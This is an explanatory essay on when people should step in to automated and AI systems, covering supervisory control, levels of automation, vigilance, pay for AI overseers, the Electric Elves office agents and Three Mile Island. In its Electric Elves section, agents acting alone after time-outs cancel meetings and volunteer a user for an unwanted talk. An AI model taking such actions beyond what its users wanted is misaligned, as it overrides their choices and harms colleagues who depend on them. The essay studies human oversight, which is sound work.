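# When people should step in to automated and AI systems, and what it costs to be early or late

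## What makes an intervention early or late

An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, pauses, stops or takes over an automated process. Autopilots, power plants, trading programs, self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) run for long stretches without direct human control, but someone is usually responsible for stepping in when they go wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The supervisor has to judge whether and when to step in, because a stop that would prevent damage at one moment may cause it at another.

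Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, imagines a driver who sees a group of preschoolers approaching and halts a self-parking car until they have passed. To extend this example, suppose the children are half a minute away and the car needs ten seconds to finish parking. If the driver presses the stop button now, the car will be left at an angle across the pavement, and the children will have to walk round it in the road. If they are already at the kerb when the car starts to reverse, pressing the same button keeps the car away from them, but pressing it two seconds later may not help.

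An intervention is early if waiting would have done little harm and either the machine would have finished or recovered without help, or the person would have learned something that changed the decision. It is late if acting sooner would have prevented harm or kept open a choice that has since gone. The time available depends on the system, so two seconds can be late in a car while an hour can be early in a chemical plant. Hindsight distorts the judgement because it makes nearly every needless stop look early and nearly every accident look like the result of a late intervention. A stop that proved needless may still have been right given what the person could see at the time.

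### What each error costs

Stepping in early disturbs work that was going well. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were developing an undersea manipulator whose operator could take control from the computer by pulling on the control stick. The stick's position might not match the arm's when he did this, so the system had to go through a special takeover state until the two matched. Anyone who interrupts a running task has a similar mismatch to correct, even if it is only between their understanding of the task and its actual state.

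An early decision also rests on less information. Herrmann describes a plant where sensors detect pressure fluctuations and the maintenance software recommends replacing a pump. The operator may ignore the warning for a while, with a spare pump ready, to find out whether the prediction was accurate. If she had replaced the pump at once, she would have paid for the repair and learned nothing about the software. She can wait because, with a spare ready, replacing the pump late would do little harm.

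Early interventions affect other people too. The driver behind a self-parking car has already guessed where it is going, and a sudden stop upsets his plan. Some alerts are false alarms, which go off when nobody needs to do anything. Herrmann notes that new predictive maintenance systems often produce many of these, and that a plant that took them all seriously would carry out a lot of pointless repairs. People who have answered enough false alarms respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all, so a system that alerts too readily can eventually cause late interventions.

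The problems with stepping in late are more familiar. Harm grows while nobody acts, and so does the wait cost, which is the loss that builds up until someone decides, including the loss to others who depend on the decision. There are also fewer options left. A leak that closing one valve would have stopped may later require shutting down the whole plant. The person who finally acts also has to rush.

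A supervisor cannot avoid both kinds of error by stepping in more or less readily. Someone who steps in at the first doubt catches more faults in time but also spoils more good work. The designers of Electric Elves, a set of office agents from around 2000, developed a formula for how long an agent should wait for its user before deciding alone.

### Four ways a person comes to act

How long a person takes to step in depends heavily on when the measurement starts. In some systems, it starts when the machine issues a takeover request, a signal that asks the person to take control or make a decision. The time budget is the interval between that request and the moment when the system can no longer cope. The takeover time is the interval between the request and the person's first deliberate control action, and it has to fit within the time budget. Researchers have measured takeover time extensively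 in drivers of automated cars. If nobody responds to the request, a well-designed system has a fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

In other cases, the person gets no request to step in and has to notice the fault. An interruption is an unrequested stop or correction, as when a user sees an AI agent editing the wrong file and stops it. The delay is measured from when the fault begins, which may be some time before the person notices it.

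A system can also announce an action and then take it unless someone vetoes it in time. Or it can show an approval prompt, which halts an AI agent until the user permits its next action. The two may look much alike on a screen, each with a proposed action and a button beside it. But if the user doesn't respond, a vetoable action goes ahead, whereas an approval prompt holds up the work.

This difference has a place on the best-known scale in the field. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and about how to divide the work between the operator and the computer. Their ten levels of automation became a standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, roughly as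 follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
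9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything without regard to the person.

Moving from the approval prompt at level 5 to the veto at level 6 means that the computer acts if the person doesn't reply, instead of waiting. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer announces its choice in plenty of time for the person to stop it. The 2000 version mentions only a restricted time. The difference matters because a veto window too short for anyone to understand the proposal amounts to level 7 with a little advance notice.

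Takeover requests fit the scale less neatly because they shift control from a high level of automation to a low one in the middle of the job, and the scale mainly describes where control sits rather than how it shifts. The 2000 paper helps somewhat by assigning separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine might do all the steering while the person still does the looking. How fast that person can take over depends a good deal on which of these jobs she has kept.

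### From noticing to effect

Correcting a fault takes five steps. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it, and then the action has to take effect. Suppose a process passes its safe limit 60 seconds after a fault begins. If understanding takes 20 seconds, deciding 5, acting 5 and taking effect 10, the last four steps take 40 seconds, so the person has to notice the fault within 20 seconds to keep the process within its limit.

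An operator who notices the problem at 10 seconds has the fix in place at 50, 10 seconds before the process reaches its limit. If she notices at 30 seconds, the same sequence ends at 70, which is 10 seconds too late. Her hand movements and the machine's response take a fixed 15 seconds, so she can make up the time only by doing 25 seconds of thinking in 15. If she notices at 45 seconds, she has no time to think. After that, nothing she does can help, although the process will still be within its limit for up to another 15 seconds.

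An intervention can come too late for the process and still come before the operator understands what is happening. Bainbridge (1983) made this point about control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*. An operator who has to act quickly can use only minimal information, and needs time to check and think before drawing on wider knowledge of the plant.

*Supervisory Control Systems* (US National Research Council, 1983) points out that an action in a process plant may take minutes or hours to have its effect. The last useful moment to act then comes well before any visible trouble. An operator who sees no response may also be tempted to act again before the first correction has had time to work.

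### Why supervisors of reliable systems are slow

The National Research Council described a growing class of jobs that carry very high responsibility but offer very little to do. Bainbridge's explanation of why such jobs produce slow supervisors starts with the designer. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

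People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge relied on earlier vigilance experiments, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. She observed that making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

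Operators who only monitor a plant also understand its current state less well. Someone who runs a plant by hand gradually builds a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator whom an alarm calls in from passive monitoring has not had that time. He is also out of practice at manual control, so he may set the process swinging and then find it hard to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He faces these problems when the plant is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

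Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow failure keeps the readings steady until it can compensate no further. In 1985 an outer engine of a China Airlines 747 gradually lost power, and the autopilot corrected for the pull to one side until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously for this reason. She considered graceful degradation, usually a selling point, to be a flaw in a machine that somebody has to supervise.

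Her practical advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is enough where the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For speeds in between, she suggested drilled responses that give the operator more time. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Boredom and the wish to keep a skill can evidently lead people to intervene unnecessarily as well as too slowly.

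Bainbridge ran no experiment for her paper, drawing instead on other people's studies and on plant practice. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a choice, and then had it fail. They looked at how quickly people made decisions after the failure and at their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on. Low awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while using the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

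A supervisor in this state is out of the loop, meaning she has lost track of what the system is doing and needs time before she can act well. In slides for SA Technologies, Endsley splits the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding the state it is in, which are the first two links of the chain. The 1995 result comes from one kind of laboratory task, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the length of the delay in a cockpit or control room.

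One response is to automate less than is possible. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. But involvement can also add work. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and now had to check the computer as well.

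### What it costs to keep someone watching

Economists have recently studied the same problem in terms of pay. Suppose an AI system gets a share *p* of items wrong, a careful check takes effort that the worker values at *c*, and the employer can see only whether the final answer was right. If the employer pays a bonus *b* for each right answer, checking earns the worker extra money only when it catches an error. The average gain per item is therefore *p* × *b*, and checking is worthwhile only if *b* is at least *c*/*p*. If *c* is $1, the bonus must be at least $10 per item when the AI gets one item in 10 wrong, $100 when it gets one in 100 wrong, and $1,000 when it gets one in 1,000 wrong.

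The employer's side gets worse at the same time. At an error rate of one in a hundred, a check that costs $1 of effort is worth having whenever an uncaught error does more than $100 of damage. An employer who must pay the $100 bonus on every item will buy the check only if an error does more than $10,000 of damage. Anywhere between those two figures the oversight would be worth its effort, and nobody pays for it. (This simple version assumes that checks catch every error and that the employer cannot fine the worker for a miss.)

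Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the general result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, firms may rationally respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Bainbridge had earlier warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, a cruder form of the last option, because operators would stop trusting it. A more promising suggestion in the summary is AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that people know which tasks to check.

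The pay argument is a model, and it does not cover pilots or drivers, whose attention can drift even though their own safety depends on noticing a fault. If the vigilance studies are right, higher pay cannot keep people attentive to a screen where nothing happens, at least not for a whole shift. Workers may also misjudge how good the AI is, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds to the theory as another influence on their effort.

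Incentives seem to matter for people who review AI recommendations one at a time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much overreliance to reward schemes that give people no reason to check the AI's advice, so they accept it even where their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that depended on the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of person and machine, but they also raised mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed. They could also lead people to rely less on the AI even where it was demonstrably better than they were.

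## Electric Elves: office agents that waited for their users to answer

A machine that can detect when it needs help can ask for it, so nobody has to watch it, but it has to decide how long to wait for an answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000, when they gave each member of a research group a software agent to handle routine office tasks. They called the system Electric Elves and each agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

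If a user was running late for a meeting, her Friday could reschedule it by messaging the other Fridays, which told their own users. Friday could also order lunch, post her whereabouts on a web page and volunteer her to speak at the group's research meeting. It reached her through a dialog box on her workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer. Friday often had only rough information about where she was or whether she planned to attend. She could have told it, but being asked every time would have been a nuisance.

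### What went wrong

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version of Friday that learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned her answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules, one for choosing the action and one for choosing whether to ask first.

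When the rules called for asking, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. Colleagues arrived at the meeting room and sat there, because nobody had told them whether the missing person was coming. Friday had issued a takeover request with no fallback. The designers supplied one: if the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday acted alone. That helped, but once the system was running around the clock it failed in new ways:

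- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its examples.
- Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after another time-out.

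Friday took the decision about the weekly meeting back too early. It had poor information and the mistake was serious, so a longer wait would have been worth some inconvenience. The 50 delays happened because Friday was correctly applying a learned rule. Each delay did little harm by itself, but the program didn't account for how much more annoying the whole series would be than one long delay.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

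*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) had already given a rule for when a program should act, ask the user or do nothing. Horvitz tried it in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook that read each e-mail the user opened and estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. Each option has one value if she wants help with scheduling and another if she does not. The program averages the two, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, to get the option's expected utility, and takes the option with the highest.

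Suppose, using made-up values, that acting scores 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if she doesn't, that doing nothing scores the reverse, and that asking scores 0.8 either way because a question is a small bother. The program should then do nothing if *p*, the probability that she wants the action, is below 0.2, act if it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If she is busy with other work, so that asking about an action she doesn't want scores only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to roughly 0.38 to 0.71.

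In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) quantified that bother. They rated how disruptive each alert would be in each state of the user's attention, then averaged over the states she might be in. A notice that covers the middle of the screen until she removes it rates as more disruptive than one that disappears by itself.

Scerri and colleagues objected that such a rule chooses once between acting and asking, as if the user were sure to answer promptly. This is a little unfair to LookOut, which did have a time-out. It asked its question, waited for a period that depended on *p*, and withdrew with an apologetic gesture if the user was too busy to reply. This did little harm because the user could still click an icon to get the same service, whereas when Friday did nothing, other people were left waiting in a meeting room.

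LookOut also had to avoid asking too soon. Horvitz's group timed several users and found that they spent longer on long messages before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

### How long to wait for a reply

The remedy that Scerri and colleagues proposed was to plan beyond the first request. A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of steps, such as handing the decision to the user, buying time and taking the decision back. The agent works through the sequence until whoever holds the decision makes it. Comparing one sequence with another requires four quantities:

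1. Decision quality is the average worth of a decision by a given party, allowing for the chance and the cost of a mistake. Call it *U* for the user and *A* for the agent.
2. The chance of a reply by time *t* depends on where the user is and how the agent contacts her.
3. The wait cost is *W*(*t*) if nobody has decided by time *t*. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, when all the harm has been done.
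4. A delay, such as putting a meeting back, has a price *C* and a size *v*, the amount of time it buys.

The simplest strategy with a time limit is to ask the user, wait until time *T*, and then decide. Its expected value is

EV(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*U* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*A* − *W*(*T*)]

where *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t* and *S*(*T*) is the chance that none has come by *T*. The integral covers the cases in which the user answers, each worth *U* less the wait cost so far. The other term covers silence, after which the agent makes its own decision and has the full wait cost to subtract.

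To find the best *T*, suppose the agent has heard nothing and considers waiting one more moment. Assume that replies are memoryless, meaning that a user who has not answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was in the first. If replies come at a rate *r* per minute, the extra moment brings an average gain of *r*(*U* − *A*) per minute, because a reply replaces the agent's decision with a better one. Meanwhile the wait cost rises at the rate *W*′(*T*). Waiting pays while

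*r*(*U* − *A*) > *W*′(*T*)

and, if the wait cost accelerates, the best *T* is the moment when the two sides are equal. Differentiating the expected value gives the same condition. (A 2026 model of when to take work back from a coding agent turns the problem round, with the user waiting for the machine.)

An example with invented numbers shows how much the reply rate matters. Let *U* − *A* be 6 and the wait cost be 0.05*t*², with *t* in minutes from the start of the meeting, so the cost rises at 0.1*t* per minute. If a reply takes 5 minutes on average, *r* is 0.2, the gain from waiting is 1.2 per minute, and the best *T* is 12 minutes. If a reply takes 60 minutes on average, the gain is 0.1 per minute and the best *T* is 1 minute. The table gives the expected gain from several rules over deciding at once.

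| Rule | Mean reply 5 minutes | Mean reply 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | +3.1 | −0.7 |
| Ask, then decide at the best *T* | +3.7 (12 minutes) | +0.05 (1 minute) |
| Ask and wait without limit | +3.5 | −354 |

A fixed limit of five minutes does fairly well for a user at her desk, but it is worse than not asking when the user is slow to reply. Even the best limit gains almost nothing with a slow user, so if interrupting her were any real burden, deciding at once would be better. The best limit depends as much on the stakes as on the reply rate. If *U* − *A* were 60 instead of 6, the best limits would be 120 minutes for the user at her desk and 10 minutes for the slow one, so a limit that suits a routine choice can be far too short for cancelling a weekly meeting.

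The Elves' users took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on a workstation, an hour to answer on a Palm and two days to say whether they would give a talk. Scerri and colleagues put estimates like these into their own version of the formula, with a wait cost that grew exponentially. For an active participant in a small meeting who was in her office, the agent scored 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for waiting without limit. For a passive participant in a large meeting who was away from the department, it scored 14.6 whether or not it asked first.

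They also proved three general results, or lemmas. Under the first, an agent should take a decision back only if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. It follows that if the wait cost rises steadily and replies are memoryless, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. Suppose the cost rises by 1 every minute and waiting gains 1.2 per minute, as above. After an hour of silence the team has lost 60, but the agent can't recover that, and a reply is as likely in the next minute as it was in the first, so waiting is still worthwhile. If the cost rose by 1.5 a minute, the agent should not have asked.

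People's response times are not really memoryless, though. An hour's silence suggests that the user is away from her phone, in which case *r* has fallen and the agent should give up sooner.

### When buying time is worth the price

An agent that can neither get an answer nor trust its own judgement may be able to put the meeting back. Suppose it does so at time *s*, by *v* minutes. The team has already lost *W*(*s*). From then on the cost grows as if the clock stood *v* minutes earlier, which adds *W*(*t* − *v*) − *W*(*s* − *v*) by time *t*. The total, with the price of the delay, is

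*W*(*s*) + *W*(*t* − *v*) − *W*(*s* − *v*) + *C*

(Scerri and colleagues print this formula with different signs in their text and in their table of equations, and the table has them right.) Without the delay the total would have been *W*(*t*). Before its price, then, the delay saves

[*W*(*t*) − *W*(*s*)] − [*W*(*t* − *v*) − *W*(*s* − *v*)]

This is the cost of the period from *s* to *t* on the old schedule, minus its cost on the new one. If the cost rises by the same amount every minute, the two are equal and the delay saves nothing. A delay reduces the cost when the cost rises faster over time, because it moves the team back to a point where the cost is rising more slowly.

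The second lemma is that a delay belongs in the plan only if its expected benefit exceeds the loss it causes. Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that waiting does no harm before the meeting is due to start, and that the agent can then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. With the best *T* in each case, the delay's benefit is about 0.1 if replies take a minute on average, 2.2 if they take 5 minutes, 1.3 if they take an hour and 0.15 if they take ten hours. If the delay causes a loss of 1, it is worthwhile only in the two middle cases. Users who answer within a minute don't need the extra time, and 15 minutes is too short to help much with those who take ten hours. Scerri and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they plotted the value of a delay for losses that grow exponentially with waiting.

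According to the third lemma, the best number of delays depends on the costs and reply times, and every number is best for some combination of them. In an office the best number is small, because each delay annoys people more than the last and leaves less acceleration for the next one to undo.

### From the formula to a working agent

Calculating a single best *T* assumes that nothing changes during the wait, but a user who would have replied in five minutes may take an hour once she leaves her desk. Scerri and colleagues therefore used a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards and penalties. A program then calculates the best action for every state, taking into account what may happen afterward. The resulting list of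 actions is called a policy.

Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, which combined factors such as the user's location, the time left and any reply she had given. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or announce that she would or would not attend. One policy had Friday ask the user, wait if she did not answer, and in some circumstances then delay the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. The designers gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, which ruled out another series of 50 delays.

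Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting cancellations for travel, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays by themselves. None of the earlier disasters happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

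This is good evidence that the new version beat the old one, but weaker evidence about the waiting rule itself. Scerri and colleagues had no comparison group, and all three of them were among the users. The new version also changed several things at once. It planned its waits, heavily penalized wrong cancellations and limited the number of delays.

Assigning speaking slots turned out to need a much simpler program. Each Friday agent bid for its user by stating whether she was able and willing to speak, and an auctioneer agent chose when to stop waiting for bids. The agents settled five of seven auctions, one of them with only four bids from nine users. People settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor who was to speak. Costs and bidding patterns hardly varied between meetings, so the designers could replace the decision process with three lines of code for "ask,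 then decide". When they replayed the logs of three auctions, the three lines closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the time remaining, compared with 25, 14 and 29 per cent for the old program.

The users adapted to their agents too. Some began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, puts privacy and social norms alongside the question of when an agent should act alone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the project under the title "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

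### What happens when the costs change

Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalties in the meeting policy and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increased, the number of these states rose and then fell. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was low, because its mistakes did little harm. When the penalty was very high, it could not risk waiting for a slow reply, so it again decided alone, even though its decisions were poor. Raising the penalty for delaying the meeting produced the same pattern, because once that penalty was high enough, Friday could be confident that postponing was wrong.

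An agent that seldom consults people may therefore be working where little can go wrong or where everything is urgent, and the number of questions it asks is not enough to tell which.

A further experiment used randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with random reply rates and decision qualities. In 70 per cent of cases, the best plan involved more than one handover of the decision. When wait costs grew very slowly, it was usually best to leave the decision with the most capable party. When they grew fast, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back. Longer plans, with several handovers and delays, were useful mainly when wait costs grew at a rate between these extremes.

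The reasoning also fits some results from robotics. In 2001, Goodrich and colleagues tested four control systems for remotely operated robots and found that the performance of more autonomous robots dropped less when their operator neglected them. Scerri and colleagues translated the four systems into strategies and obtained curves of the same general shape. This is modest support, because they were fitting published results rather than predicting new ones.

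### Limits that users set for themselves

Some users wanted some control over when their agents asked them, so the designers added safety constraints. A user could forbid a state, such as a meeting moved to lunchtime, or an action in a given state, and could also require a state or an action. One constraint stopped Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user was coming.

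If the constraints forbid every action in a state, the program also forbids the state itself and any earlier action that might lead there. Where constraints conflict, the program avoids forbidden things first, then meets as many requirements as it can, and only then looks for the highest expected value. Scerri and colleagues merged all the users' constraints into ten distinct ones, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and made planning 28 per cent faster.

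Constraints suit users who know something about themselves that the program does not. If a user is in her office at the time of a meeting, she might forbid the agent to do anything except ask her, because she knows she will answer. If she is wrong, the agent can only ask and wait, which was the original fault.

### What the model takes as known

Calculating a waiting time with the formula requires values for the user's reply rate, the harm caused by waiting, and the worth of the user's and the agent's decisions. Scerri and colleagues used rough estimates and found that small changes around their chosen settings hardly altered the policy. At other settings the policy could change sharply, especially when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user.

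Small errors in the waiting time also matter little in the illustrative example. With a mean reply time of 5 minutes, waiting 6 or 24 minutes instead of 12 reduces the gain from 3.7 to 3.3 or 3.6. But if the agent believes the user is at her desk when she has only her handheld, it waits 12 minutes instead of 1, and the team ends up 5.2 worse off than if the agent had never asked.

Some of these inputs can come from data. *Coordinates* (2002) describes a system that estimated the probability that a user would attend a meeting and combined it with dollar values she had put on being interrupted. It is harder to estimate how much better her decision would be than the agent's, because only one of the two decisions is carried out.

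The meeting policy also treated any answer from the user as correct. Bainbridge's point that operators need time to think applies here too. A user who glances at her phone and presses a button may do no better than Friday. In that case, *U* is close to *A* and there was little reason to ask.

The model treated each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues noted that sending one user many requests at once reduces the chance of a prompt reply to any of them, a problem that also arises when robotaxis share a small remote staff. Each Friday agent also did not account for what the others were about to do, so it might interrupt its user about a meeting that another user's agent was going to postpone anyway.

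They left reversible decisions for future work. If the user can easily undo what the agent has done, its mistakes do less harm, *A* moves closer to *U*, and the best waiting time shrinks towards zero.

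## Three Mile Island and the nuclear rules on how soon operators can be relied on

Unlike the office agents, which asked their users before acting, a nuclear plant's emergency systems start by themselves, and the operators can then override them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators cut back an emergency system that was properly compensating for a leak, and took more than two hours to close off the leak.

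### The first eight minutes

The plant's second reactor was running at 97 per cent power when the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. The steam generators remove heat from the water that circulates through the reactor, so this water grew hotter and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The reactor shut itself down as designed eight seconds after the pumps stopped, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, which still needed cooling.

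At 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

The pressure kept falling, but 48 seconds into the accident the water level in the pressurizer began to rise. At two minutes, the low pressure triggered high-pressure injection, two large pumps that poured in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators judged the amount of water in the whole circuit by the pressurizer level, which was still rising. They had been trained never to let the circuit "go solid", meaning fill completely, because without the steam cushion the pressure is hard to control and the system may be damaged. So at about four and a half minutes, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than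 100 gallons a minute.

His response to the level gauge was sensible, but the crew should have recognized from the falling pressure that water was escaping. A minute later the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose further even though the circuit was losing water, and the crew responded by draining off more.

The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back injection. Over the first 100 minutes the circuit lost some 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute, and the pumps had been supplying about three times that rate. Frederick therefore intervened early. Leaving the pumps on might have filled the pressurizer, but that was a much smaller danger than uncovering the core.

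Eight minutes in, his colleague Craig Faust found that two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators, and opened them. A maintenance tag had covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The delay in opening the valves had no significant effect on the outcome, although it distracted the crew from the leak.

### Two hours with the valve open

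The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a block valve, a backup for the relief valve. One of several clues that they needed to was the temperature of the relief valve's drain pipe, which reached 285°F. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F meant an open valve. But the pipe always ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of just over 200°F from before the accident. He also expected the pipe to take some time to cool after the relief valve had opened and shut.

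Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. At about 20 minutes, instruments showed an unusually high neutron count, a sign that steam was displacing water in the core. The crew did not connect these signs with a leak from the relief valve. About 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and Faust later testified that he got no useful information from them. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was equally puzzled, because he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low.

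Soon after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared the pumps would break and, following their training, turned off all four by 5:41, so water was no longer being forced through the core.

The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. During a conference call shortly after 6, Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had asked whether the block valve was shut, which may have prompted them to close it. Frederick gave two other explanations in testimony: that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and that the crew could think of nothing else to do. In two of these three accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the night believing that the relief valve was closed.

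Closing the valve stopped the loss of water but did not replace the water already lost. The crew waited almost another hour, until about 7:20, to turn high-pressure injection back on, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had stood uncovered. The early intervention had also led to a late handback, the return of control from the person to the system.

### Thirty minutes without the operators

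Before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers were already asking how far to rely on operators to act quickly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, traces the question to 1978, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to set a time criterion for deciding which urgent actions to automate.

Britain and much of western Europe now use a fixed period before relying on operators. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that automatic systems should be able to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help. The rule applies to design-basis faults, which are those the designers must show the plant can withstand.

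The period begins when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. For the next half hour, the designer may not count on any action by the operators, who need that time to notice the problem, work out what it is and plan a response. Suppose the indication comes one minute after the fault and the necessary actions take six minutes. The designer may assume that the operators start 31 minutes after the fault and finish at 37, so the automatic systems must be able to cope for at least 37 minutes. If analysis shows that the crew would need 35 minutes to be ready, the assumed start moves to 36 minutes and the finish to 42.

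The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also uses 30 minutes but counts from the fault itself. If a slow fault gave no sign for ten minutes, the association's rule would leave the crew 20 minutes to think, whereas the British rule would still leave them 30. The association allows designers to rely on earlier actions if they can justify them and the crew regularly practises them in a full simulator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of suitable minimums.

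The half-hour figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are stressed, surrounded by alarms and not yet fully aware of the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Three Mile Island fits that premise well, since Frederick cut back injection within five minutes. But the crew misread the plant for much longer than half an hour, so waiting that long would not have been enough to correct their diagnosis.

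A person who is already controlling a machine may need much less time. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who can make most faults safe by stopping the crane. Unlike a supervisor who is out of the loop, the driver already knows what the machine is doing.

### How the American standard counts time

In the United States, engineers wrote a method for calculating the time separately for each action. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, is a standard for deciding which safety actions a designer may leave to operators and which must be automatic. It divides the response into three intervals:

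1. Indication runs from the start of the event to the first sign of it in the control room.
2. Diagnosis runs from that sign to the earliest moment at which the designer may assume that an operator acts.
3. Manipulation is the time to carry out the actions, with at least one minute for each.

Suppose the indication comes after one minute, the designer allows ten minutes for diagnosis (an invented figure), and the task takes six manipulations. The operator finishes at 17 minutes. If the plant can last 25 minutes without the action, the designer may leave the action to a person, but if it can last only 15, the action has to be automatic. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes a further condition, that a single wrong manipulation must not take the plant beyond its design limits.

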